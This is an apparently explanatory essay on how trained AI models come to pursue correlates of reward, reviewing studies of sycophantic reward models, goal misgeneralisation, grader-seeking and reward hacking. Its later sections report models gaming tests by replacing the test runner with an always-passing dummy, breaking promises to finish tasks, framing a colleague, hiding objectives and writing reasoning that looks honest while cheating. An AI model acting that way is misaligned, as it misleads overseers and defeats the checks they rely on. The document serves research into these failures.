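Here b measures how strongly training optimizes for the reward. If the model originally agreed half the time and agreement adds 0.41 to the reward, each unit of b multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5. The model agrees 88% of the time when b is 5 and 98% when b is 10, although the people who judged the answers preferred agreement only 60% of the time.

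This resembles the two stages of the lever experiment, with agreement in place of the light. But the light gradually stops being rewarding when no food follows it, whereas a frozen reward model keeps rewarding agreement.

Measurements suggest that reward models often reward agreement with the user. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models favoured correction on most questions, but gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30% to 40% of them. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set produced more agreement on those questions and less on the rest.

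In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions that each model could judge correctly by itself. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored it above the right one between 24% and 63% of the time. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer also made the models much more likely to score a wrong answer above it.

Length can become part of the reward in the same way. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between length and score in a standard reward model, even though the training data contained no explicit preference for length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO with a reward model raised the average length of one model's answers on a chat test from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

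Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones penalised wordiness so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Developers had trained the newer models on data chosen to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

### Paying for steps and for agreement with oneself

A process reward model, like a critic, gives feedback before an answer is finished. But a critic predicts whether the answer will succeed, while a process reward model is usually trained on labels that mark only whether each step is correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that a correct step may not lead toward a solution.

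If training rewards each good step, the model can get more reward by changing how many steps it takes. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models wrote more and more steps when training combined step scores with a score for the whole answer. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a different way of comparing step scores penalised answers with many steps, and the model learned to put everything into one long step.

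*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained with a judge model that rewarded useful intermediate behaviour, such as inspecting the footage. After 30 updates, this reward kept rising while the reward for finished work fell. The agent continued to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result.

A model can also supply its own reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model answers a question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. This can work because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. But if a model answers 12 to a problem 45% of the time and the correct answer, 15, only 30% of the time, the method rewards 12. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under simple assumptions, this kind of reward drives a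 model towards its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right.

A model can also learn to give consistent answers instead of correct ones. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model trained on science questions and rewarded for matching the majority vote among its own answers. Late in training, its working on two unrelated problems contained the correct results, but it gave 0 as the final answer to both every time and received the full reward.

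The failure is not inevitable. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority votes can replace checked answers and describes the conditions for success as unsettled. The risk seems greatest when a model trains for a long time without any external check on whether the consensus is right.

### Bonuses that an outer loop learns

In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked what reward a designer should give an agent if the designer judges the agent's success by a separate measure. They proposed searching through many reward functions, training an agent with each, and keeping the one whose agent scored best on that measure.

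The best reward functions often reward steps toward a goal as well as the goal itself. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) describes an experiment in which agents searched for food hidden in boxes in a small grid world. The most successful reward functions rewarded the agents for opening the boxes as well as for getting the food. An agent that is still learning rarely finds food, so a reward for opening boxes helps it discover what leads to food.

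Later methods adjust the bonus gradually instead of searching for it. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), the policy learns to maximize the sum of the task's reward and a learned bonus, while an outer process changes the bonus so that the policy earns more of the task's reward. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) applies the same idea to an agent's whole lifetime, which may include many attempts at a task. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) cites evidence that rewards learned over many lifetimes can also help other kinds of agents and agents in a changed environment.

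The designer values opening boxes as a way to get food, but the agent's reward function gives a bonus for opening them in itself. The bonus stays useful as long as the outer process keeps checking it against success. If that process stopped and someone emptied the boxes, the agent could keep earning reward by opening them.

### How a slight confusion of means and ends can ruin a policy

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant that learns from her choices can't tell whether she likes vegetables or eats them for her health. The paper's general point is that people choose things partly for what they expect to follow, so a reward model trained on their choices may reward means as if they were ends.

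Their main example has three states: an ordinary state with a reward of 0, the means with a reward of −1, and the end with a large reward M. The agent spends most of its time in the ordinary state and must pass through the means to reach the end. In each state it can try to move on or to stay. Moving on from the ordinary state works only with a small probability, p, but moving on from the means always works. After reaching the end, the agent always returns to the ordinary state.

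Suppose M is 20 and p is 1/15. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 15 steps in the ordinary state, then one at the means and one at the end. It earns 19 over these 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best possible result. An agent that goes to the means and stays there earns −1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

Now suppose the learned reward is slightly confused:

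learned reward = (1 − c) × true reward + c × value

The degree of confusion, c, is 0 if the reward model pays only for ends and 1 if it pays each state's full value. The means has a high value because the end is one step away. If we set the ordinary state's value to 0, the means is worth 16.8 and the end 18.9. A little confusion therefore changes the payment at the means a great deal:

| Degree of confusion | Learned reward at the means | Learned reward per step for always moving on | Learned reward per step for staying at the means | True reward per step of the better-paid policy |
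|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.12 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 0.15 | 1.66 | 1.26 | 1.66 | −1 |

The switch happens when c is about 0.13. Above this, the policy that gets the most learned reward is the worst one for the person. Reaching the end still gives far more reward than the means does, but it also sends the agent back to the ordinary state for a long time, while the means gives reward on every step.

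Less confusion is enough when the end is rarer and more valuable. When p is small and M is large, the critical degree of confusion is roughly p + 1/M. With a probability p of 1 in 1,000 and a reward M of 10,000, it is about 0.0011. In the extended version of the paper, Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion c leads to the worst policy if p is below c/3 and M above 9/c². For a confusion of 1%, this means a probability below 1 in 300 and a reward above 90,000. These conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary, as the table shows.

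The theorem means that for any amount of confusion, however slight, there is some version of this task in which it leads to disaster. It doesn't mean that slight confusion ruins every task.

Standard reward learning can seriously confuse reward with value. Suppose people compare two short clips that start in the same state and end in different ones. They judge each clip by its reward plus the value of its final state, but the learning method assumes they consider only the reward. The starting state's reward is the same for both clips, so only the difference in final value affects the choice. With unlimited data, the reward model learns the value function itself, so c is 1. In the three-state example, if p is small, M then needs to be only slightly above 1 for the learned reward to favour the worst policy. With longer clips, the model learns a mixture of reward and value.

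The argument assumes that people judge value correctly, that the agent finds the policy with the highest average learned reward, and that nobody updates the reward model after seeing what the agent does. For an environment to be sensitive to the confusion, highly rewarding states must be hard to revisit, and the agent must be able to spend a lot of time in states with high value but low reward.

In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder to reach a key that it needs to complete the level, and completing the level ends the game. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which a learned reward model gave the agent reward for climbing, and the agent stayed on the top rung instead of going on to the key.

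They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients in treatment often start by resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the reward model rewards each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist gets the most reward by never moving on to the longer exercises. Similarly, a system rewarded for steps towards being shut down could get more reward by taking such steps indefinitely without ever shutting down.

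These two cases are hypothetical. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-state example and that their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real reward models. The mechanism seems less relevant to a chatbot that writes one answer and stops, because it has no intermediate step to linger at between rewards. Agents that work for many steps are more exposed to it. The video-editing agent could inspect footage repeatedly but finish only once, which may be why it so often failed to finish.

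### Remedies and their limits

One way to keep a reward model accurate is to update it with judgements of the policy's current behaviour. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a frozen critic ranked answers well while the model behaved normally, but less well when one model almost stopped finishing its answers. In another run, they cut answers off after 1,024 tokens, and almost none were complete. The critic overestimated the model's success rate by about 0.4 from the start, and accuracy on separate problems fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. When they allowed 4,096 tokens and refitted the length correction and threshold on 512 newly checked answers, the reward stayed close to the true success rate. The longer limit probably helped too, so the benefit of refitting is uncertain.

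If people favour agreement, a reward model retrained on their new judgements will learn to favour it again. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is strongest when people judge replies to their own prompts, because they share the mistakes in those prompts. If so, independent judges would help, but the researchers have not tested this.

Developers can also remove a known correlate from the reward. Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activity for long and short correct answers, and removed the part that distinguished them. Across five reward models, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04, with little loss of accuracy. The same method could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

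Removing one correlate may make the policy exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for length. Its answers got shorter, but it also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

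Standard tests can miss this because they score a fixed set of answers, while the policy later writes different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on fixed answers alone can always tell a successful fix from one that moves the problem elsewhere. They recommend examining the trained policy's own answers and tracking several features at once. None of the 30 published fixes they surveyed came with enough evidence of this kind.

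Their warning also applies to more encouraging results. The method in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, which rescales the reward according to length, kept answers at 1,178 tokens while the model's score on the chat test rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Despite this large improvement, the model could still have become more flattering or overconfident.

Checked outcomes avoid the problem of a biased predictor, at least where a reliable check exists. They also help when training still uses a learned score. In the video-editing study, the researchers lowered the reward for intermediate behaviour to zero between updates 20 and 30, leaving only the reward for the final result. This reduced the late decline, but the intermediate reward added little. The agent scored 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 when training used only final results from the start. *Stop Summation* recommends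 adding checked answers to step scores, but one training run with both still collapsed after the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores.

The remaining option is to reward an agent only for changes in the prediction, as in potential-based shaping. In the three-state example, the agent would get a bonus for reaching the means but no further bonus for staying there. Marklund and colleagues also describe a study by Bradley Knox and others of learned rewards that measure how much worse an action is than the best available one. In the same example, this reward would be 0 for moving on from the means and about −2.1 for staying, so the policy that maximized it would be the right one. But Knox and colleagues found that agents did badly in a set of tasks when the learned reward only approximated this measure.

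Potential-based shaping, which rewards differences in potential between successive states, does not remove a bias already in the main reward. Lamparth and colleagues point out that when a model writes a single answer and stops, this shaping adds the same amount to every possible answer to a prompt. Long or flattering answers therefore keep whatever advantage the reward model gave them.

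## Whether trained AI agents come to pursue correlates of reward

Training on a biased reward can make a language model's answers longer or more flattering, but this doesn't show that the model aims at length or flattery. It may have formed a habit, or it may be aiming at a high score. Even when the reward is correct, an agent can learn to pursue the wrong thing, because other things accompany the reward throughout training.

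### Goals and reinforcers in a trained policy

Suppose the delivery robot that always heard a chime on arrival has finished training and now heads for chimes by whatever route works. Chimes are then a goal of its policy, but they are not learned reinforcers in the strict sense, because a reinforcer changes later behaviour through learning. The robot's network no longer changes, however many chimes it hears.

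A chime can also be a reinforcer without being a goal. During actor-critic training, a chime that raises the critic's prediction strengthens whatever the robot just did, but the robot may still learn only to carry parcels to doors. In training without a critic, only the reward strengthens behaviour, yet the policy may still learn to pursue chimes.

A goal of the policy could become a reinforcer in at least three ways:

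- The robot keeps learning after deployment. If a critic that values chimes is still running, unexpected chimes act as learned reinforcers until it learns that no reward follows.
- The robot grades its own work. If it counts a delivery as successful whenever it hears a chime, and training uses its verdict as the reward, then chimes bring reward. This wouldn't by itself favour false deliveries over real ones, since both end in a chime. But nothing would correct the false ones, and the robot would learn to prefer them if they were quicker.
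- The robot influences its training data. If it chooses which of its past runs go into the next round of training, and picks those with the most chimes, training will strengthen chime-seeking even though nobody rewards chimes.

### Turner's argument and the replies

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning methods that adjust the policy directly, such as PPO, do not usually produce agents that pursue reward itself. He used *reward optimiser* to mean an agent that reliably prefers getting reward, even without doing the task, over doing the task unrewarded.

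Turner's argument is the one shard theory uses to explain why the boy would refuse the electrode. In his example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, which strengthens the robot's computations about trash. If the robot later learns about the button, it will foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of collecting trash, so it will leave the button alone.

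Turner argues that training selects for anything that always goes along with reward just as strongly as it selects for getting reward, so selection alone doesn't show that agents will pursue reward itself. For example, if the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't want that above everything else.

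Critics made three main replies. One is that, in practice, reward doesn't perfectly track the intended task. If a set of software tests has a gap, a policy that works out what will pass the tests scores higher than one that tries to write good software, so training should gradually favour it. Turner's robot avoids this pressure only because its trainer presses the button at exactly the right times.

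Another reply is that some systems search for reward while they run. A developer can have a language model write many answers, then use the one that a reward model scores highest. The game-playing program AlphaZero looks ahead and chooses moves by their estimated chance of winning.

The third reply is that the kind of training Turner considers can produce a policy that pursues reward. Suppose an agent can pull either of two levers, and only the left one gives reward. A network without memory learns to pull left, and if the reward moves to the right lever, it keeps pulling left unless further training changes its weights. But a network that receives its recent rewards as input, and has trained through many such moves, might pull the wrong lever five times and then switch, with no change to its weights. A signal that such a network uses as evidence of reward could even act as a learned reinforcer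 without further training.

Turner later argued that reports of *reward hacking* do not settle the dispute, because people use the term both for seeking the reward signal for its own sake and for *specification gaming*, in which the model finds an unintended solution, such as hard-coding the answers that the tests expect. He thinks researchers have seen almost only specification gaming. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers tried to lead their model Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

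He also doubts that we can settle the question by reading a model's written reasoning. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well, or repeating what people write about AI. Or it may want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, when he thought that agents would learn about reward too late for training to build their main goals around it. Language models, however, have already read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. He still predicts that standard training will not spontaneously produce a system that both chooses reward over the task in more than 70% of clear choices, across varied tasks, and tries to influence the reward signal.

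When an agent pursues a correlate of reward, there are three possible explanations, which make different predictions:

| What the agent has learned | If it discovers that something else now earns reward | If its usual actions no longer reach the correlate |
|---|---|---|
| The correlate is an end | It keeps pursuing the correlate | It finds another way to reach it |
| The correlate is a means to reward | It switches to whatever earns reward | It finds another way, as long as the correlate still brings reward |
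| A habit | It carries on as before | It repeats the usual actions |

Turner expects correlates of reward to become an agent's main goals, while his critics expect capable agents to treat them increasingly as means. The middle column works like devaluation in rats.

### Agents that ran past the coin

The best-known early evidence comes from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else was rewarded. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

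An agent that ignores the coin will still often bump into it. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agents had learned a goal that fitted the training levels as well as the intended one did. The reward was correct throughout, so they had not exploited a mistake in it. Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a different goal.

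They also examined the critic's estimates for 950 images from the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Then they made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the agent ran on through the wall all 114 times it got there.

The actor was therefore going right, while the critic assigned high value to being at the wall. If training had continued in these levels, reaching the wall would have produced a positive prediction error, and passing through it would have produced a negative one. The wall would have been a learned reinforcer even though the agent's goal was to go right, so an agent's learned reinforcers can differ from its goal.

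These agents could hardly have been treating the end of the level as a means to reward, because they saw only the screen, had no memory, and had no way to find out what earned reward after training. It is harder to tell whether they pursued the end of the level for its own sake or just had an elaborate habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles. A maze experiment gives stronger evidence against habit. The agents had learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and when the cheese was placed elsewhere, they still found their way to that corner through mazes they had never seen, which a fixed sequence of moves can't do.

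In another game, agents collected single-use keys to open chests, and only opening a chest gave reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though they needed only half of them. Some kept trying to reach the keys displayed in their own inventory for the rest of the game.

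Learned reinforcement may explain how this goal formed. The agents trained with a critic, which predicts future reward. Picking up a key in a training level brings an agent closer to opening a chest, so the critic's prediction should rise and strengthen key-collecting before any chest opens. Langosco and colleagues suggest more simply that keys are easier to learn about because agents collect them more often than they open chests. Either way, the agents learned to pursue keys, which were useful in training only for opening chests, and kept pursuing them when they were no longer useful.

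### A model trained to please a reward model

Language models can learn what earns reward by reading about it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used this to build a model with a hidden objective, so that teams of researchers could practise uncovering it. They trained it on invented documents describing biases that reward models supposedly have, and then trained it to exploit most of those biases. The model also exploited biases left out of this later training.

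Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. The documents described 52 biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, needless decimal places, film recommendations and reminders to vote. The researchers had the model write several answers to each prompt, counted how many biases each answer exploited, and trained the model to prefer the answers that exploited the most. They held five biases out of this training by removing every example in which one of them appeared or could have applied.

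After the training, the researchers wrote 100 prompts for each bias they tested. The model had become more likely to exploit the five held-back biases as well as the ones it had practised. Training it to imitate high-scoring answers instead did not generalise to the held-back biases.

Separate habits can't explain this, because nobody had rewarded the model for the five behaviours. It had only read that reward models score them highly. The model acted on this inferred link between the behaviours and reward, whereas rats that could only infer that a clicker led to food would not press a lever to hear it.

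The model's behaviour fits best with treating each bias as a means to a high score. Before the last stage of training, which taught it to hide its objective, the model could also explain that its odd phrasing came from biases in reward models. But it may have learned to play the part of the AI described in the documents, without aiming at a score. Sheshadri and colleagues found one internal feature that was active both when the model exploited various biases and when it read the documents about them. This suggests the behaviours have a common source, though the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects.

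A devaluation test would help. The researchers could train the model on new documents reporting that developers had fixed the reward models, and see whether it still put chocolate in recipes. Whatever the result, the original experiment shows only that a model can acquire such an objective, because the researchers wrote the documents and chose the training examples to produce it.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

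In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to cheat in ordinary training can also misbehave in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or through invented documents, and then trained it on real tasks that it could cheat on. Researchers call the spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

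Other groups have found much weaker effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced the study at the UK AI Security Institute with four public models. The programming tasks allowed three tricks, including ending the program before the tests ran and returning an object that compared as equal to any expected answer.

All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the tricks, even though it also asked the models not to use them. Other misbehaviour varied between tests and models. Among the runs that relied on the documents alone, the most affected was that of a small model, which misbehaved in 12.8% of cases on average across six tests. Most of this came from one test, in which the model had a chance to frame a colleague and misbehaved in 65% of cases. In runs that combined the documents with the prompt,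 three models became more misaligned overall and one became less so.

Golechha and colleagues also found that a model's written reasoning can be misleading. When they penalised a model for moving far from its original behaviour, it still learned to cheat, but its reasoning read as though it were solving the problem honestly.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov gave two public models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, no information about cheating. Both discovered ways to cheat in a varied set of programming tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote something like "let's cheat" first, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet the rates of wider misbehaviour on Anthropic's six tests stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi had also sometimes failed before training.

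The cheating carried over only partly to new tasks. Both models tried to cheat more often in unfamiliar programming tasks, and sometimes invented new tricks. In a maze task, they could have exploited the file that calculated the reward, but they often didn't look for it. The few times they found it, they exploited it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them. A general drive for reward should have increased cheating more evenly, wherever there was reward to gain.

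Cheating may be more serious under other conditions. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on examples of fairly harmless cheating also cheated when that required causing serious harm and evading oversight.

None of this wider misbehaviour is a clear case of a correlate becoming a goal. Framing a colleague never accompanied reward in training, so it can't have gained value by association. More plausibly, a model rewarded for cheating comes to act like the sort of character who cheats, and such characters do other bad things. This may also explain why the results vary so much. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that documents about reward hacking teach a model to see it as a single trait, which it may then connect with a malicious character. Habits explain most of their results on the cheating itself, and pursuit of apparent success may explain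 the rest.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct test is to change what a model believes will earn reward and see whether its behaviour follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it does what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

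The method has three steps:

1. The researchers generate thousands of documents, such as memos, articles and training manuals, from an imaginary world in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite. They also make a second set with the preferences swapped.
2. They train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what the grader and the leaders prefer, and never show an AI acting on it, so the model has no example to imitate.
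3. They give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

The two parties must have opposing preferences. In early trials the documents described only one party's preference, and models assumed that everyone else shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's preference might have been trying to please its users.

In one task a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain editing tool, but the model can't finish its programming work without it. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, saved during reinforcement learning and before any safety training:

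| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

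The researchers also used preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. They trained 36 copies of each of four versions of o3 and averaged the results over 14 kinds of task. As reinforcement learning went on, the models sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and EU law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of these other parties against each other. The trend toward the grader was clear in some tasks and mixed in others.

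Models that had learned to cheat were also more sensitive to the grader's preferences. For one such preference, ordinary GPT-OSS 120b shifted towards the grader's choice by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that had learned to tamper with tests shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

This seems to conflict with Yudelson and Ivanov's conclusion that cheating models have no general drive for reward. The two findings are consistent if following a grader's criteria is easier than investigating what they are. The documents contained the criteria, whereas in the maze the models had to discover them.

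The late version of o3 broke promises about 87% of the time before reading any of these documents, and nearly stopped once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. It changed without any new experience of reward, so it was not breaking promises out of habit. Finishing the task can't have been its overriding goal either, since it mostly gave that up. To a large extent, it seems to have treated finishing tasks as a means to the grader's approval.

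The reason approval mattered is less clear. Højmark and colleagues point out that their method can't distinguish a model that wants approval for itself from one that wants it for something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The model might also be following a learned rule to meet whatever standard applies. Researchers could test between the first two explanations by convincing the model that a grader still scores its work but that the scores no longer affect anything. A model that wanted approval only as a means would then have no reason to seek it.

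The results come close to the choice Turner used to define a reward optimiser. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty and OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished, it usually kept its promise and left the task undone. But a model can have other reasons to keep a promise, and these models weren't trying to change the reward signal, as Turner's prediction requires. The grader's approval is arguably a correlate of reward. Training adjusts a model using a number that the model need never see, but the model can think about the grader's checks and plan to pass them. On this reading, the models don't pursue the number, as Turner says, but they do pursue something very close to it, as his critics say.

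The size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence of growth comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and training on thousands of documents may change a model in unintended ways. The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. It usually identified the right party, but in three of four kinds of task it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader.

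Studies of models' internal activity offer some independent support. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents its grader internally during training, and that suppressing this representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. The model was therefore using information about the grader, whether or not it wrote that information down.

### Inoculation prompting

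Developers can influence what a model learns from a reward without changing the reward. In *inoculation prompting*, they tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting, and leave the instruction out later. The model is still rewarded when it cheats, but it isn't disobeying anyone. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, this was one of three measures that worked in Anthropic's 2025 study, along with preventing the cheating and adding varied safety training.

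Turner holds that reward strengthens the computations behind an action. If so, adding a sentence to the prompt that permits cheating can change what a model learns, even if the model cheats in the same way and gets the same reward. Training would then strengthen following permission rather than ignoring a rule.

Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse of inoculation. Partway through training, they added a prompt telling models that cheating was evil, but kept rewarding it. Cheating dropped for a while and then returned, and the models never mentioned the prompt in their reasoning. After about 50 training steps, one model cheated slightly more on one test and was otherwise unchanged. This is only weak evidence against the idea behind inoculation, because the model had already learned to cheat before it saw the prompt.

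Inoculation can also leave problems that ordinary tests miss. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that a model seems fine until something in its context triggers the bad behaviour. The model also keeps cheating, because training still rewards it.

### Breaking the correlation in training

The obvious way to keep an agent from pursuing a correlate of reward is to include training cases without the correlate. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often agents missed it, and more random levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

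In other games, agents need more varied training before they stop pursuing the correlate. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region near the corner of the maze, agents still relied on its location until the region was quite large. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested how often training levels must separate the correlate from the goal in three maze games. In two of them, agents given ordinary training pursued the correlate until about 10% of levels separated the two. In the third, where the correlate was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough for agents to stop pursuing it.

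A rare failure barely lowers the average score. If the best possible score in every level is 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in one level out of 1,000, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 per level on average, which is too little for training to correct reliably. But it may lose the full point in the unusual level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore used training methods that look for levels with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, and repeat those levels more often.

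An ideal version of this training provably prevents the problem. In practice, all the methods tested worked in the corner maze when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The best one worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the correlate from the goal, but it needed to know the highest possible score in each level. When it had to estimate that score, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. Most of the methods can only repeat unusual levels that have already come up in training, so they can't help if none do. All of them also need the reward to be correct in the unusual levels.

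That last requirement is hard to meet when the correlate is the grader's approval. A developer can move the coin away from the wall, but every training case has a grader, and the grader's judgement determines the reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what the grader will approve will score well however varied the tasks are. If the grader sometimes rewards the wrong thing, a model that does what the developers intended will score worse than one that follows the grader, so training on those cases favours following the grader. Better grading removes that advantage, but then the two models behave the same way in training and get the same reward.
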